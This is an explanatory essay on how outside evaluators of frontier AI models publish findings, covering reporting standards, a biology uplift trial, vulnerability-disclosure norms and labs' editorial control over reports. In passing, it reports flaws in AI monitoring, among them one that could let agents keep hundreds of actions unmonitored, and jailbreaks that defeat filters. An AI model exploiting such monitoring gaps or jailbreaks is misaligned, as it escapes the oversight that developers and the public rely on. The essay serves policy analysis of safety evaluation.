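Commercial secrecy is harder to separate from safety. According to Reuters, information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. A new training method, for instance, might be a valuable trade secret and also the reason a model's reasoning has become harder to read. The company has a fair claim to keep the method from competitors, but a much weaker one to keep it from a government institute or a reviewer who has promised confidentiality.

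Avoiding embarrassment is never a good reason to withhold a finding, but it can influence what goes into a report even if nobody deletes anything. McCaslin and colleagues warn about developers that report only on models with safeguards in place, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be after a jailbreak. Charnock and colleagues worry about pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary because it caused no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness.

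McCaslin and colleagues also cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Nobody has shown that an AI developer has done anything comparable, but the Vioxx case shows why a company's assurance that it withheld nothing important isn't enough.

### What the reporting standards ask for

STREAM is the most detailed proposal for what developers should report. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its checklist has 28 items, some of which are alternatives to each other. Most are basic facts, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the source of any human baseline.

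The more demanding items concern interpretation. A report should state what result would have changed the company's conclusion and whether anyone wrote this down before the test. It should also state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements among them. Readers could then tell whether the decision was rushed or divided, which they can't learn from a table of scores.

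Even a sensible change to a test can confuse readers if the developer doesn't document it. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed ProtocolQA, a public multiple-choice test, to require open-ended answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could no longer compare the score with results from the original version.

STREAM rates how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a company could score well by describing a weak test perfectly. The rating is still useful because a full description lets critics see that the test is weak.

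ISED's guidance applies more broadly, to developers, governments and independent researchers. Under it, evaluators should share as much as they safely can, starting with the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold dangerous datasets, insights from attacks on safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data, but the guidance doesn't mention trade secrets.

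SecureBio accepts redactions of protected intellectual property and states whether they materially affect its conclusions. When disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the company's, so readers don't have to rely on a few sentences quoted in a system card. It gives developers overall statistics rather than results for each question, which makes it harder for them to tune a model to the test.

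METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access, NDTV reports. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the general scope of Anthropic's redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

These standards have much in common, partly because the same people helped to write them. Staff of METR and SecureBio helped to write STREAM, and both organisations have adopted AEF-1, the evaluators' shared standard. The agreement is less significant because developers have not committed to the same rules.

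### A biology trial and the reports that withhold more

A trial of AI help in a real laboratory shows how much researchers can publish about a sensitive subject. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, internet access and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI models blocked on their computers.

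Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus in the laboratory. Their only instruction was safety training and a lesson in using AI models, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged success didn't know which group a participant was in.

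Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five without (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

A pooled analysis that the researchers designed after the trial estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a large benefit. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

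Because the team published the trial's design and numbers, readers can work out how little the main result rules out. If AI help had really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would still have had less than a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A headline of "no significant effect" would have sounded far more reassuring than the evidence justified, and one about the 21 steps would have sounded too alarming. Readers can also see that the trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier.

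The researchers registered their main measure in advance and their analysis plan before they learned which group was which, so outsiders can tell the planned comparisons from the pooled estimate that came later. The trial's design and results would not help anyone make a weapon, but full transcripts of novices questioning unfiltered models might, so the case for publishing the transcripts is weaker.

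Developers' reports on their own sensitive tests often give readers less information. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a controlled trial of whether AI helps people plan to acquire a bioweapon. McCaslin and colleagues think such trials can be very informative but may have limited value if outsiders can't scrutinise the method. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the participants' plans, but it would have had much less reason to withhold how it recruited participants, how graders scored the plans, or how widely the scores varied.

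OpenAI's system card for Astra is a better example of selective disclosure. Its numbers are detailed enough for readers to see how the treatment of refusals affected the verdict on biology. But OpenAI withheld its attack scenarios, so readers can't check whether the test questions match them. An outside biologist who had read both the scenarios and the questions could report whether they match without revealing either.

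### Where the comparison with software flaws breaks down

Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately, give the company a deadline to fix it, and then publish. The delay works because publication is much safer after a fix, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry.

This works well for flaws in the software around an AI model. American government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI described them only after it had fixed them. When METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's internal agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues.

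A dangerous capability usually has no such fix, because there is no faulty line of code to replace when a model can help a novice through a difficult procedure. The developer can add filters, restrict who gets access or withdraw the model. But a jailbreak may defeat the filters, and another company's model may soon have the same ability, so the ability could be just as dangerous after a 90-day deadline as before it.

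Evaluators should still publish such findings, because when the developer can't remove a danger, other people have to protect against it, and they can't do that until they know about it. Nobody can patch GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge of biology, for example, but the company whose DNA-screening algorithm it beat in SecureBio's tests may be able to improve the algorithm. An evaluator should tell that company early and in detail, then publish the general finding once the company has had time to respond.

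Jailbreaks fall between the two cases. Developers can often block a particular jailbreak, but the same method may work on several companies' models. ISED suggests sending the details securely to developers and government institutes and keeping anything that would help an attacker out of public reports. Some details may have to stay private for years, because a method that fails on the newest closed model may still work on an old open-weight one.

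The headline finding should come out much sooner. It is most useful to customers and governments at or before a model's release, but the first joint US and UK test results appeared four weeks after release. An evaluator could publish a short statement at release and the evidence later.

### Who controls publication under the 2026 agreements

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

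The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Two proposals were to have employees observe evaluators as they worked and to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. These measures would address this fear more directly than control over a report would, but an observer could discourage staff from speaking frankly.

Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

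Both replies leave the companies considerable power over what evaluators publish. Anthropic confirms that it can block a new evaluator's report. OpenAI's reply does not specify how much counts as confidential, and a contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The terms that have since become public vary widely.

| Arrangement | What the company controls | What evaluators can say about redactions |
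| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No approval; limited redactions, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the content |
| Anthropic's middle tier | No approval; redactions | Evaluators can dispute redactions publicly |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | Approval before publication | Unclear |
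| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in | Redaction of any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | The report discusses how much the redactions matter |
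| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July and August 2026 | Broad public summary only; redaction of sensitive information | Evaluators couldn't disclose redactions independently |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these. CNA, an Asian news broadcaster, reports that METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Companies have also tolerated harsh criticism under earlier arrangements. In May, METR published its view that Anthropic's risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

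An evaluator may be allowed to publish its conclusions but not the evidence for them. METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic left out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, also allow redaction of the evidence behind a conclusion. If an evaluator reports an alarming finding without the evidence, readers can't judge it and the company can more easily dismiss it.

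SecureBio's principles give developers no authority to conceal unfavourable findings, yet it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its work with the company. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has used this power to suppress anything, but SecureBio could state in each of these reports that Anthropic had to approve it.

The monitoring test shows the widest gap between what a company learned and what the public learned. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. These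 are software flaws, so the safety reasons for keeping the details secret should weaken once someone independent confirms the repairs.

#### What employees tell evaluators

OpenAI also lets Apollo publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

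The reasonable case for the rule is that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, so evaluators should check before they publish. But some of the most useful things employees know are never recorded. If an engineer says that colleagues routinely ignore a certain alarm, there may be no document that confirms it, and OpenAI would have little reason to attest to something so damaging.

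The right to report a refusal helps only if readers can judge how serious the refusal is. "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement" could refer to a trivial detail or a serious failure. Apollo should at least be able to name the statement's subject, such as how staff respond to alarms. OpenAI could also agree to give its board written reasons for each refusal.

#### Pressure that no contract removes

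METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after feedback from OpenAI. They told Reuters that OpenAI had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

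Even full editorial control can't remove this pressure, but publishing a list of substantive changes made after the company's comments would show readers some of its influence.

### Public summaries and full reports for trusted bodies

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement only that an assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. Each would set out the scope, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the company hadn't yet addressed. The company would publish a response, with a timetable and its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

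Quarterly reports would match the default schedule under California's SB 53, which requires reports on the risks of developers' internal use of AI. A regular schedule would also help readers notice when a report is missing. But detailed reports take longer to write and lead to more arguments over redactions. Evaluators should publish urgent findings without waiting for the end of the quarter.

Even a detailed public report has to leave some things out. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the developer's model report. ISED also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and developers, and would give developers enough detail about vulnerabilities to fix them.

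Parts of this system already exist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details with particular outside organisations, including national institutes. METR has acted as a trusted reader for Anthropic. For its updated review of the February risk report, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version and tried to indicate where non-public evidence had influenced its views.

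METR's Frontier Risk Report had less outside checking. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies before writing the public one. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR removed some supporting context from the public version without marking each omission. No other body compared the private and public versions on the public's behalf.

Tiered disclosure requires the public to trust the body that reads the full report, and both governments and nonprofits can have reasons to go easy on developers. Still, a body with less to gain from a reassuring answer is a better judge than the developer, and without tiered disclosure, usually nobody outside the developer sees truly hazardous material.

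The body's statement should be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. Readers learn very little from "We have reviewed the redacted material." It would be more useful to say whether the body saw everything it asked for, whether the public version omits an unfavourable finding, and whether an expert who read the full version would judge the risk differently. Two bodies with different funders could answer these questions separately, and readers would learn something if the answers differed.

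Redactions should also expire where possible. A trade secret about a model loses value after a few generations, and a repaired flaw becomes safer to describe, though a dangerous biological method may never be safe to publish. The evaluator could post a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day it finishes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one word would almost certainly change the code. When the full report came out, anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

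A trusted body also needs the right to contradict a misleading summary without the company's consent. In the most serious cases, Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body, though they expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments remain voluntary. METR's right to publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions is a more limited version of this protection, and other developers could add it to their agreements now.
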